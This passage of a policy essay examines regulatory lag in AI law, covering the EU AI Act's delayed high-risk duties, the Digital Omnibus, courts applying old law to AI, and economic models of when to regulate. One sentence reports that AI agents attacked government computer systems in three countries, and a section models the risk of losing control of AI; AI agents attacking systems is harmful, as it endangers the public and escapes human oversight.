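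In May 2025, three months before the deadline, Euronews (2025) found that it was unclear in at least half of the member states which authority would get the job. Most countries had sent ministry officials to a recent meeting of the EU's AI Board, and only five had sent regulators. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries.

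The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted again on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Nine states had named both kinds of authority, 12 had made some progress and six had named none. Denmark had met the deadline with a law that took effect on the day itself. Germany, France and the Netherlands, three of the EU's largest economies, still had only draft laws. Germany's cabinet had approved its draft in February 2026, but both chambers of parliament had yet to pass it.

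By then, all 27 states had listed the authorities that protect fundamental rights, which the Act also requires. This was easier because a government could list bodies that already existed. Naming a market surveillance authority often requires a new national law that gives the body powers and sets penalties. Many governments therefore had to go through a second, national legislative process, with its own decision delay.

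Under its general power to enforce EU law, the Commission can open legal proceedings against states that fail to name their authorities. Such cases can take years, so they are a poor way to meet a deadline that is months away.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act and two product safety laws. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments on 26 March, and negotiators reached a deal in May. The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the high-risk duties.

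An EU law normally enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, which here would have been 13 August. The old duties would then have applied for 11 days. Lawmakers avoided this by making the Omnibus take effect on the third day instead.

The Omnibus took about eight months and the Act about 39, so the EU changed its AI law nearly five times as fast as it had made it. But moving a date is easier than designing a system of rules. The deadline also gave everybody involved a reason to compromise, because without an agreement companies would have had duties that the Commission itself thought they could not yet properly meet. The EU also checked the Omnibus less thoroughly than usual. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several European rights groups, criticises the lack of a proper impact assessment and the rushed timetable. Caroli accepted that there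 was neither time nor data for a proper assessment, but rejected the Commission's description of the changes as technical, because some of them reopened hard-fought political bargains.

Caroli also thought the Commission could have moved faster by proposing only the new dates, a "quick fix" that she estimated might have passed in as little as a couple of months. The Commission instead put the postponement in a package with disputed changes, including wider permission to process sensitive personal data. Companies therefore spent more than eight months unsure whether they had to comply by August 2026.

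The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once it had confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, after six months' notice for stand-alone systems and a year's notice for AI in products. The latest possible start dates would have been December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Parliament and Council rejected this mechanism and made those dates fixed.

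The Commission's version would have let the rules apply early if the standards were ready, but Caroli warned that it would give companies a reason to hold the standards back. Industry supplies many of the experts who write them, and every month of delay would have postponed the duties for the whole industry, up to the final date. Late standards do not automatically postpone fixed dates, but they can still contribute to a delay, as they did when the fixed date of August 2026 was moved.

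The Omnibus also shows how fast the EU can act on a specific harm. The Commission's proposal did not ban "nudifier" apps, which make intimate images of people without their consent. The Parliament added the ban during the negotiations, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It began to apply on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission published its proposal. As in Britain, the practice had identifiable victims and few defenders, and companies did not need a technical standard to understand the rule.

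### A correction or only more time

Supporters of the postponement argue that the EU would otherwise have enforced rules before companies had a practical way to follow them. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the postponement in its preamble to delays to standards and national authorities, and warns that keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly. A small company selling exam software could in theory have devised its own way to comply in August 2026, but it might have had to start again when the standards arrived. Large companies could have afforded this more easily.

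Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the extra time. The postponement was limited, and the transparency rules began on schedule. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities started enforcement on 2 August 2026.

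Raposo argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act's problems lie in its design, so a company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still lack it in December 2027. She also doubts there will be enough testing bodies with the right expertise, and expects smaller firms to remain unsure how many separate assessments their products need. She does praise the nudifier ban as a good rule that closes a real gap.

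Her charge is too sweeping, because some of the other changes dealt with design. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, can now supervise AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance, according to Cooley (2026), another law firm. The Act therefore depends less on national authorities that do not exist yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission must also request standards covering both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that a company can follow one set. That could make compliance simpler, but it gives more work to standards bodies that are already late. Her warning about timing looks stronger, because the remaining standards may arrive close to the new deadline.

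The rights groups behind the AlgorithmWatch analysis criticize the postponement from the opposite side to Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of companies. The groups think the EU should have kept the safeguards and put more effort into guidance, standards and enforcement. They point out that schools, employers and police forces already use AI, so every month of delay leaves people without the protections the Act promised. They also fear that powerful companies will use the time before a law applies to try again to weaken it. The groups had one partial success. The Commission had wanted to let companies skip the public register if they decided their own product was not high-risk, but the final law still requires them to register, with less information.

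Part of the postponement's effect will outlast the 16 months. The high-risk rules do not cover systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless the maker later changes the design significantly. The original Act included this exemption, but the postponement lets 16 more months of products qualify for it. If a company starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

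The speed of AI companies could help regulators here, because few AI products stay the same for long. A hiring program that replaces its underlying model might lose its exemption, depending on what regulators count as a significant change. But the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid such changes, which could leave employers using older and less accurate software.

### Companies that prepared for the old date

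The postponement put companies that had prepared for the original deadline at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies sell hiring software in Europe. The first spent 2025 and early 2026 writing documents, testing for bias and hiring compliance staff to be ready for August 2026, while the second did nothing to prepare. After the postponement, the first company has paid for this work up to 16 months earlier than it had to, while the second can spend its money on new features or lower prices.

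There seems to be no estimate of how much companies in the first group spent. Some of their work is still useful because the duties are largely the same, and customers such as banks may prefer a supplier that is ready. The law firm Cooley advised clients to keep preparing, and another, Lewis Silkin, warned that risk management and documentation take considerable time to build. Law firms earn money from such work, but the advice is sensible for a company that expects no further delay.

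A company that expects another postponement has a reason to wait. If many companies wait, more will be unready in the autumn of 2027, and the case for another delay will look stronger. National governments have a similar reason to delay, since a parliament with a crowded agenda can put off its law on AI authorities if it thinks the EU will move the date again.

If a second postponement moved at the pace of the first Omnibus, the Commission would need to propose it by late March 2027 for it to take effect before 2 December. Several of the standards will probably still be unfinished in March, and the Commission's guidance on how to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale is not due until 2 September. The Commission would therefore have to guess whether companies will have the standards and guidance they need, unless it uses the quicker procedure that Caroli recommended in 2025.

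## Whether the law is really far behind

Older laws already applied to some uses of AI before the AI Act's high-risk duties did. In 2021, an employer in Paris who rejected applicants because of their race was breaking the law, whether a manager or a computer program had sorted the applications. The 79 months between the Act's proposal and its high-risk duties therefore measure the regulatory lag only where no suitable older law applied.

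### Four problems that people call lag

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objected to the common picture of law and technology as runners in a race. That picture treats each as a single thing whose progress somebody could measure. The law consists of many rules, and a new machine may leave most of them working as before. Traffic rules, for example, still made sense after cars got electric windows. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who struggled with a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns.

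Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, still thought the metaphor contained some truth, because new technology does cause legal problems. She sorted these problems into four types. The AI examples in the table show that moving faster would help with some types more than others.

| Problem | Example from AI | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| New conduct needs a new rule | Companies have no general duty to test whether a new model could help attackers | A faster legislature, once researchers know what to test for |
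| Nobody is sure how an old rule applies | Training a model on copyrighted books may or may not be legal | Faster courts, or a statute that settles the question |
| A rule covers too much or too little | Nevada's first law on driverless cars also covered cars that could park themselves | Faster amendment, but not faster adoption |
| A rule has outlived its reason | Speed limits that allow for slow human reactions may not suit driverless cars | Regular reviews, using crash data |

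In Hendrix (2025), *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, the law professor Ryan Calo describes how Google asked Nevada for a law on its driverless car. Legislators wrote one that applied whenever a computer did what a driver would do. Makers of luxury cars then noticed that their lane correction and adaptive cruise control counted too, which meant special licence plates and a $10 million bond. Nevada had to repeal the law within a year. The state had acted early, but its legislators had modelled the law on the only driverless car they had seen.

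Lawmakers often try to keep laws from falling behind by writing rules that name no technology, but Bennett Moses argued that this has limits. A law that requires anti-lock brakes favours one product. Setting a maximum stopping distance on wet roads instead would treat all brakes alike, but it would unfairly penalise a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Only a rule as broad as "everyone must act so as to preserve human life" would cover every invention, and a rule that broad would not lead any carmaker to build a safer car.

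### Old law, adapted law or new law

*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) sets out a method for choosing between old and new rules, in which lawyers first work out what they are unsure about. With a driverless car on a motorway, they may be unsure whether the speed limit applies, whether it should apply, or who should decide. If the limit exists because people react slowly, perhaps it should not apply, but if it exists to save fuel, it makes as much sense as before. As for who should decide, a court can interpret the limit, but a transport agency knows more about roads.

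The next step is to choose a default while the doubt lasts. Lawmakers can permit the technology until someone shows that it does harm, or restrict it until its makers show that it is safe. Crootof and Ard point out that this choice determines who has to campaign for a change. The people harmed by a permitted technology are often scattered and poor, so they find it harder to organise than a few rich companies facing a restriction. A mistaken restriction on AI may therefore be easier to correct than a mistaken permission.

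Lawmakers should choose a remedy only after that. They can stretch an existing rule by analogy, which is quick, but later courts may keep following a bad analogy. They can write a new rule if the old one no longer achieves its aim. They may need to rethink the whole system of regulation if no existing body has the power or knowledge to deal with the problem.

If a chatbot gives tenants bad advice about eviction, consumer law already applies if the company advertises the advice as reliable. It is less clear whether the rules on who may practise law should cover a chatbot. They are meant to protect people from incompetent advisers, which is a reason to extend them, but a ban might leave poor tenants with no advice at all. A court could decide the consumer law question quickly, while a legislature is better placed to decide whether to extend the rules on legal practice.

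Crootof and Ard believe that most existing law works for most new technologies most of the time, and that lags are the exception. They adapted the wording from a well-known remark by the lawyer Louis Henkin about how often countries obey international law. Their claim is a specialist judgement, and they did not count rules or technologies.

### The argument for general law

Dickinson goes further, arguing that lawmakers should rarely write rules for a particular technology. He would rely mostly on the common law, the general rules on matters such as negligence and fraud that judges have developed case by case. In his view, officials can't gather enough information to write good detailed rules for a fast-moving technology, and such rules also let them enforce selectively.

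One of his examples is the lift. American courts dealt with early lift accidents under the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures then passed many detailed statutes. In many states nobody under 18 could operate a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. New York barred women from operating lifts before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

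Dickinson thinks the common law can cope with chatbots too. A company can be liable for defamation even if nobody meant to write the false statement. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company faced liability for printing a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". A company whose chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime could also be liable if it designed the system carelessly, or if it kept publishing the claim after learning it was false.

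Cases involving physical injury are harder, because a victim may not be able to show why a neural network made a car swerve. Dickinson replies that courts can ease the burden of proof. They sometimes infer carelessness from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it. A federal court let claims against Toyota over sudden acceleration go ahead even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software fault.

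The common law did worse with railways. In 1842 a Massachusetts court ruled that railway workers had accepted the risks of the job, partly because it thought they were best placed to prevent accidents. Better brakes and automatic couplers later made that untrue, but the rule gave companies little reason to install them. According to Bennett Moses, only about 17% of new American freight cars had train brakes in 1890. Congress made safety equipment compulsory in 1893, so it took a statute about one technology to correct an outdated general rule. Some of the lift statutes were sensible too, since they required safety clutches and automatic doors.

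### What courts and agencies have done with old law

Copyright has caused the most doubt. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and courts must decide whether this covers training AI on copyrighted works. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on the question for the first time, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. It held that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using material derived from the company's legal summaries to develop a search tool.

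The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, but lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reach almost immediately, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Madigan argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) that the reasoning threatens makers of generative AI too. He wrote it for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners.

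Two California judges had already ruled on generative AI in June 2025. One held that Anthropic could train on books but not keep a library of pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The other ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that its model hurt their sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both rulings depended on the facts of the case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in October 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the judge could decide without a trial. Rights holders filed eight more AI copyright suits in November, according to Harfield's (2026) *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

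Courts have found it easier to apply other old laws. In May 2025 alone, American judges did so in three areas:

- **Defamation.** A Georgia judge ruled against a radio host who had sued over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.
- **Product liability.** A Florida judge allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated the design of its app as a product. The company later agreed to settle.
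- **Discrimination.** A California judge let job applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide claim against Workday, whose software screens applications, under a statute from 1967.

Consumer law has needed little adapting to cover AI. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, finalised an order under a 1914 Act against Workado, which had advertised a tool as 98% accurate at spotting AI-written text. In testing, the tool was 53% accurate on general text.

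An old law helps only if somebody enforces it. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases in which a seemingly neutral practice has unequal results, which is how biased software usually discriminates. The statutes did not change, and private claims such as the one against Workday could continue, but applicants lost much of the government's help. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 29 European AI experts, few of whom worked in industry. They broadly agreed that how long AI rules last would depend more on enforcement than on scope or technical detail.

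### Italy in 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, four months after its release. Its main objection was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing so much personal data, according to ANSA's *Privacy watchdog blocks ChatGPT for illegal data harvesting* (2023). The Garante was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which had applied since 2018 and gave regulators emergency powers. The rule and the regulator already existed, so the only delay was in recognising the problem.

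According to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had until 30 April to explain clearly how it used personal data, ask users their age, and let people object to the use of their data in training. The Garante lifted the block on 28 April, and OpenAI made many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. They replaced that study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users instead of about 8,000. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, only a small fall in their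 routine work. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in those two days.

*Beyond Code* (2025) found that the productivity of Italian open-source developers fell by 6.4% during the block and returned to normal afterwards. The harm to programmers was therefore probably small and brief. They could still use other AI tools, and some Italians seem to have used VPNs to get around the block. None of these studies measured the effect on other users.

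In its formal case, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains that Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish office in February 2024, so the case should have passed to the Irish regulator. No other European data authority had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

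Regulators have had more success with quick interventions. Under pressure from the Irish regulator, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts in June 2024. It resumed nearly a year later with better notices and an easier way to object. In October 2025 the Garante restricted Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images, about seven months before EU negotiators agreed to ban such apps. These cases support the claim that old law can cope with AI, but they are weaker support for Dickinson's argument, because the GDPR is a detailed modern statute with its own regulators.

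### China in 2023

China wrote new rules almost as quickly. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after the release.

The final measures were milder than the draft. They dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model to stop it repeating banned content, and they exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public in China. But companies whose services could influence public opinion still had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Baidu, which had been testing its chatbot Ernie Bot with a limited group since March, opened it to everyone on 31 August. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered.

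China could move fast because government departments issued the measures without a legislative vote, and companies already had to register some algorithms under rules from 2022. The fast process also produced rules that severely restrict free expression, since chatbots must uphold "core socialist values". Technical guidance from February 2024 tells companies to check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and many of the banned subjects are political. An elected legislature could not copy the procedure without giving up much of the debate and court review that protect people from bad rules.

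### What old law handles poorly

Most old law deals with harm after it happens. Someone who sues must usually show an actual or imminent injury. A model that could help a stranger plan a cyberattack has not yet caused an injury, so nobody has a claim.

Courts also can't easily make a whole industry test products the same way or report the results. They can punish a company for carelessness, which gives others a reason to test, but each company still decides what to test and what to publish. Legislatures can set common duties. For example, California's law on the most advanced models, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The law passed in less than nine months and took effect in January 2026.

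Litigation can be slower than legislation. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020, a month before OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers. The appeals court ruled 76 months later, after GPT-6 Astra had been released and Ross had closed. The case took almost as long as the AI Act took to get from proposal to high-risk duties, and it settled a much narrower question. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the broader question of training on copyrighted work was still open in November.

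A slow ruling differs from a slow statute because courts normally apply their reading of the law to what the parties did years earlier, whereas a new statute usually covers only future conduct. AI companies that copied books in 2021 may have to pay for it in 2027, so they had some reason to be careful throughout. However, authors had to wait for any payment, and companies did not know what the rule was.

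### Where the lag is real

| Problem | Law that already applies | How far behind it is |
|---|---|---|
| False advertising of AI products | Consumer law | Hardly at all |
| Defamation by chatbots | Defamation law | Hardly at all, though claimants may lose |
| Biased hiring software | Discrimination law | Little, but applicants may not know that software rejected them |
| Personal data in training | The GDPR in Europe | Little in Europe, more in the United States |
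| Copyrighted work in training | Copyright law | Years, until higher courts settle the question |
| Injuries from AI products | Negligence and product liability | Partly, because fault can be hard to prove |
| Dangerous abilities in new models | EU duties since August 2025 and a few state laws | Far behind in most countries |
| Risky use of AI inside the companies that build it | Very little | Far behind almost everywhere |

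The law can lag far behind a product in one country and already cover it in another. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so no American regulator could have blocked ChatGPT on the privacy grounds that Italy's regulator used.

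## Regulating early or waiting

When no existing law covers a danger, lawmakers can write one based on the little they know now, or wait until they know whether the danger is real and which rule would reduce it. Either choice can be a mistake, and the better choice depends largely on which mistake would be harder to undo.

### The option to wait

In finance, an option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something later. A real option is a similar right over a practical decision. A company that owns a site for a factory can build now, or watch the market for a year and build only if demand appears. Waiting has value because the company could not recover the cost of a factory that nobody needed.

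*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this idea to AI bills. Rinehart argues that a regulator who has not yet acted also holds an option, so a new rule should bring enough benefit to make up for losing the chance to write a better one later. When a new technology develops faster than the law, he thinks the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

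Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, compared passing a law to investing in a productive asset, because lawmakers cannot recover the resources spent on a rule that fails, are unsure how much good it will do, and can usually postpone it. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, describe a later version of this model, in which waiting is worth more if the uncertainty will soon fall and if the law would do little good in its first years.

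*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) argues that lawmakers also gain more by waiting when the rule is precise. If Congress required one particular test of whether a model could help hackers, the test might be useless within a year. A general duty to take reasonable care would last longer, so Congress could adopt it earlier with less risk. But companies would have to guess what counts as reasonable until a court ruled on it.

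Rinehart denies that waiting leaves AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 AI-related regulations, standards and other governance documents at the federal level, as well as consumer protection, product recalls and court cases. These measures work well for false advertising but much less well for dangerous abilities in new models, which few existing laws cover. For the most extreme risks, he thinks any rules should be federal and that detecting a danger matters more than preventing it. Putting detection first is reasonable only if the government can act soon after it detects a danger.

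Rinehart also admits that waiting hurts companies that use AI in their products and services. For example, a bank that doesn't know what rules will apply in three years may put off using AI to decide on loans, or have to rebuild its system later. He uses this to explain why Meta supports federal legislation on children's apps. Following one federal law would be easier than following many state laws and fighting lawsuits, even if Meta would also like to burden its competitors.

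Acting early doesn't always give companies certainty, though, as the late changes to the EU's and Colorado's AI laws showed.

### Technology that is hard to reverse

People who argue for waiting assume that a law is hard to undo, but a technology can be harder to undo. Colorado took two years to replace its AI law, whereas no legislature can recall a model once people around the world have copied its weights. Lawmakers who wait can therefore also lose an option, the chance to prevent the release. This is the power problem in the Collingridge dilemma.

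Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* describes companies that try to make their products hard to remove by expanding quickly where the law is unclear or hostile, then relying on their many users to lobby for them. People call this "Travis's law", after Travis Kalanick, who used it extensively as head of Uber. Most American high school and college students already use generative AI for schoolwork, so a legislature that wanted to ban it from homework would face similar resistance even if no company had planned it.

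Bocconi's *When to Step in* summarises a study by the economists Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren that compares approving business activities in advance with correcting them afterwards. The threat of correction can make companies behave better, but it can also deter them from useful projects. Companies can weaken the threat by making reversal more costly, for instance by merging two platforms' systems soon after a takeover. Regulators approved Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission sued to undo it in 2020 and lost in November 2025. Ottaviani and Wickelgren favour control in advance for digital markets, where uncertainty and the cost of reversal are both high.

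### Slow adoption while learning

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each sector, such as banking or education, uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster will eventually reveal this and damage the sectors using it, some of which cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that pupils learn less with them.

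A sector should switch when its gain from the new technology exceeds its expected loss. Three numbers determine how likely the loss is in any year:

μ × λ × η

Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration starts with a 20% probability, given the evidence so far, that the technology is dangerous (μ). If it is dangerous, a disaster reveals this at a rate of 5% a year (λ), and a sector using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back (η). A sector that switched to the technology at once would therefore have about a 0.5% chance of being trapped in a disaster in the first year. Each year without a disaster makes danger less likely, so after 20 such years μ would be about 8% and the yearly chance of being trapped about 0.2%.

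In this illustration, the old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, it reaches every sector in about 40 years under the best plan. If it grows by 3.8%, that takes almost 60 years. The formula implies that in the faster case the first sectors should switch sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer.

Faster growth can justify slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less. If the damage is smaller than the benefit, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

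In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman argue that companies left alone adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They suggest taxing its use sector by sector or barring it from the riskiest sectors until a set date. They call such a ban a regulatory sandbox, though it involves no supervised trial and looks more like the AI Act's separate treatment of high-risk uses.

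The 40- and 60-year figures are unsuitable as advice. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of experts about existential risk. They also assumed that growth cannot exceed 4% a year and that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Generative AI reached about half the population within three years, so it is too late to follow the first decades of their plan. Their more useful finding is that the possibility of large, hard-to-reverse damage justifies slower adoption, even for a risk-neutral planner.

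### Who gains from the timing

Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that a law's timing can matter as much as its content, because it affects who receives the benefits and who bears the costs. When the EU postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months, software makers avoided the expense during that time, while job applicants went without the protection. A company's view about when to regulate is therefore weak evidence of what is best for everybody. Gersen and Posner defend limits on when legislatures can act, partly because these can stop members from timing laws to suit themselves.

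Legislators who would reject a difficult reform that started today may accept one that starts later, as Fagan explains in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*. But a later start date can also weaken the law. In Fagan and Khan's model, people prepare less for a rule when its date is further away. For example, residents have a reason to move behind a sea wall that the government promises to build soon, but much less reason if they expect the flood to come first. This is an argument for acting earlier, although a wall built too early may be in the wrong place. Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same result, so their model fits hospitals preparing for cyberattacks better than AI companies preparing for duties they dislike.

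### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate any real danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI is harmful (p = 0.2). A rule would stop the harm, but would waste 10 units of money if the AI were harmless (C = 10). If the harm is real, it causes a loss of 5 units in the current period (h = 5), and the loss grows 1.5-fold each period (g = 1.5). A law needs k periods to take effect. If lawmakers wait one period, they will learn for certain whether the harm is real.

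If they start now, they risk paying for a needless rule. The expected cost is:

(1 − p) × C = 0.8 × 10 = 8

If they wait and the harm turns out to be real, the law will apply one period later than it could have. People suffer one extra period of harm, and that period comes k periods from now, when the harm has grown. The expected cost is:

p × h × g^k

| Periods before a law applies (k) | Cost of starting now | Cost of waiting, harm growing 1.5-fold | Cost of waiting, constant harm |
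|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 7.6 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 11.4 | 1 |

A legislature that could act instantly should wait, because waiting loses 1 and starting loses 8. A legislature that needs six periods should start now, because it is choosing whether the law applies in period 6 or period 7, and by then the harm is about 57 units a period instead of 5. If harm is growing, slow lawmaking is a reason to start sooner, though people often treat it as a reason to be patient. With constant harm (g = 1), the length of the delay doesn't affect the choice, since waiting adds one period of the same harm however long the law takes.

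In the same example, the instant legislature should start only if it thinks the chance of harm is above 67%, while the slow one should start if it thinks the chance is above 15%. If a period is a year, six periods is close to the AI Act's 79 months from proposal to high-risk duties.

### Changing the assumptions

Lawmakers rarely learn the truth in one period. The median study in Gabashvili's collection came out more than 15 months after the newest model it tested, and one study seldom settles a question. If learning takes longer than one period, waiting allows several periods of harm. A legislature that needs three periods to make a law should start now if learning would take two, because waiting would lead to a loss of 8.4. Even a legislature that could pass a law instantly should act now if learning would take four periods.

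Regulators may also learn too little by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, or expanding a technology to see what happens. Learning by doing risks spreading something harmful that nobody can withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. They prove that in their model this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

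The proof assumes that a regulator can measure a technology's scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from continued development. They wrote this in June 2026, before news organisations reported that AI agents had attacked government computer systems in three countries.

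An early rule may be badly designed. Suppose a rule begun now would stop only half the harm until lawmakers replaced it with a better one, begun a period later. In the six-period case, starting now would then save 5.7 instead of 11.4, less than the 8 it costs, so waiting becomes the better choice. Early rules can do other damage. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that required social networks to verify users' ages. Small networks found compliance too expensive or impossible, and Bluesky withdrew from the state.

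However, lawmakers who start a law now can still drop it before it applies if they learn after one period that there is no harm. If the preparations have cost 2 by then instead of the full 10, the expected cost of starting now falls from 8 to 1.6. For any law that takes two periods or more, starting now is then better than waiting.

In *Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline*, Molk and Rowell (2016) compare the ability to drop a rule to a put option, the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. In their example, one policy is certain to bring $300 million in benefits, while another has an equal chance of bringing $500 million or nothing. The risky policy averages only $250 million, so it looks worse. But if regulators can quickly switch to the safe policy when the risky one fails, the average rises to $400 million before switching costs. Because regulators would switch only half the time,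 the risky policy is better as long as switching costs less than $200 million.

Rules can be hard to replace because they change the industries they govern. When Molk and Rowell wrote, entering New York's taxi business cost more than $1 million, and people who have paid that much will fight any reform that makes their licences worthless. A costly licence to train large AI models could give its holders the same motive. Setting review dates in advance makes a rule easier to repeal, but its opponents still need enough votes.

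The illustration also assumes that a rule works, but Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that rules that slow AI development might not. Gan studied two promises that a government might want to make together: that the monthly risk of losing control of AI will stay below a ceiling, and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. In Gan's scenario, which uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

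To keep both promises, safety research would have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. At the assumed pace of research, this would take at least 17.2 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. The company has 30 months, so if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed, no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

Gan's main policy has the company work only on safety at first and then develop its models on the original schedule. Because computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late can repeat the same development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Nobody has measured how productive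 safety research is, so these figures show what the answer depends on but do not predict the risk.

### Preparing before deciding

Lawmakers can also try to shorten the delay. Cutting it from six periods to two in the illustration lowers the cost of waiting from 11.4 to 2.3, which makes waiting the better choice again. Winter and Bullock make a similar case in *Radical Optionality*. They think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but start building the ability to regulate, because hiring experts, creating legal powers and setting up secure ways to share information take a long time. Their proposals include reporting duties for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, definitions that regulators can update faster than a statute, and the capacity to test models before release.

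This answers part of Rinehart's argument, since a government that relies on detection needs people and information. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible. That is plausible for reporting, but less so for the mandatory testing before release that they also include, which could delay a product. Some of their proposals would also need a new statute, and a legislature that has failed to pass AI rules may be just as slow to grant powers to prepare them.

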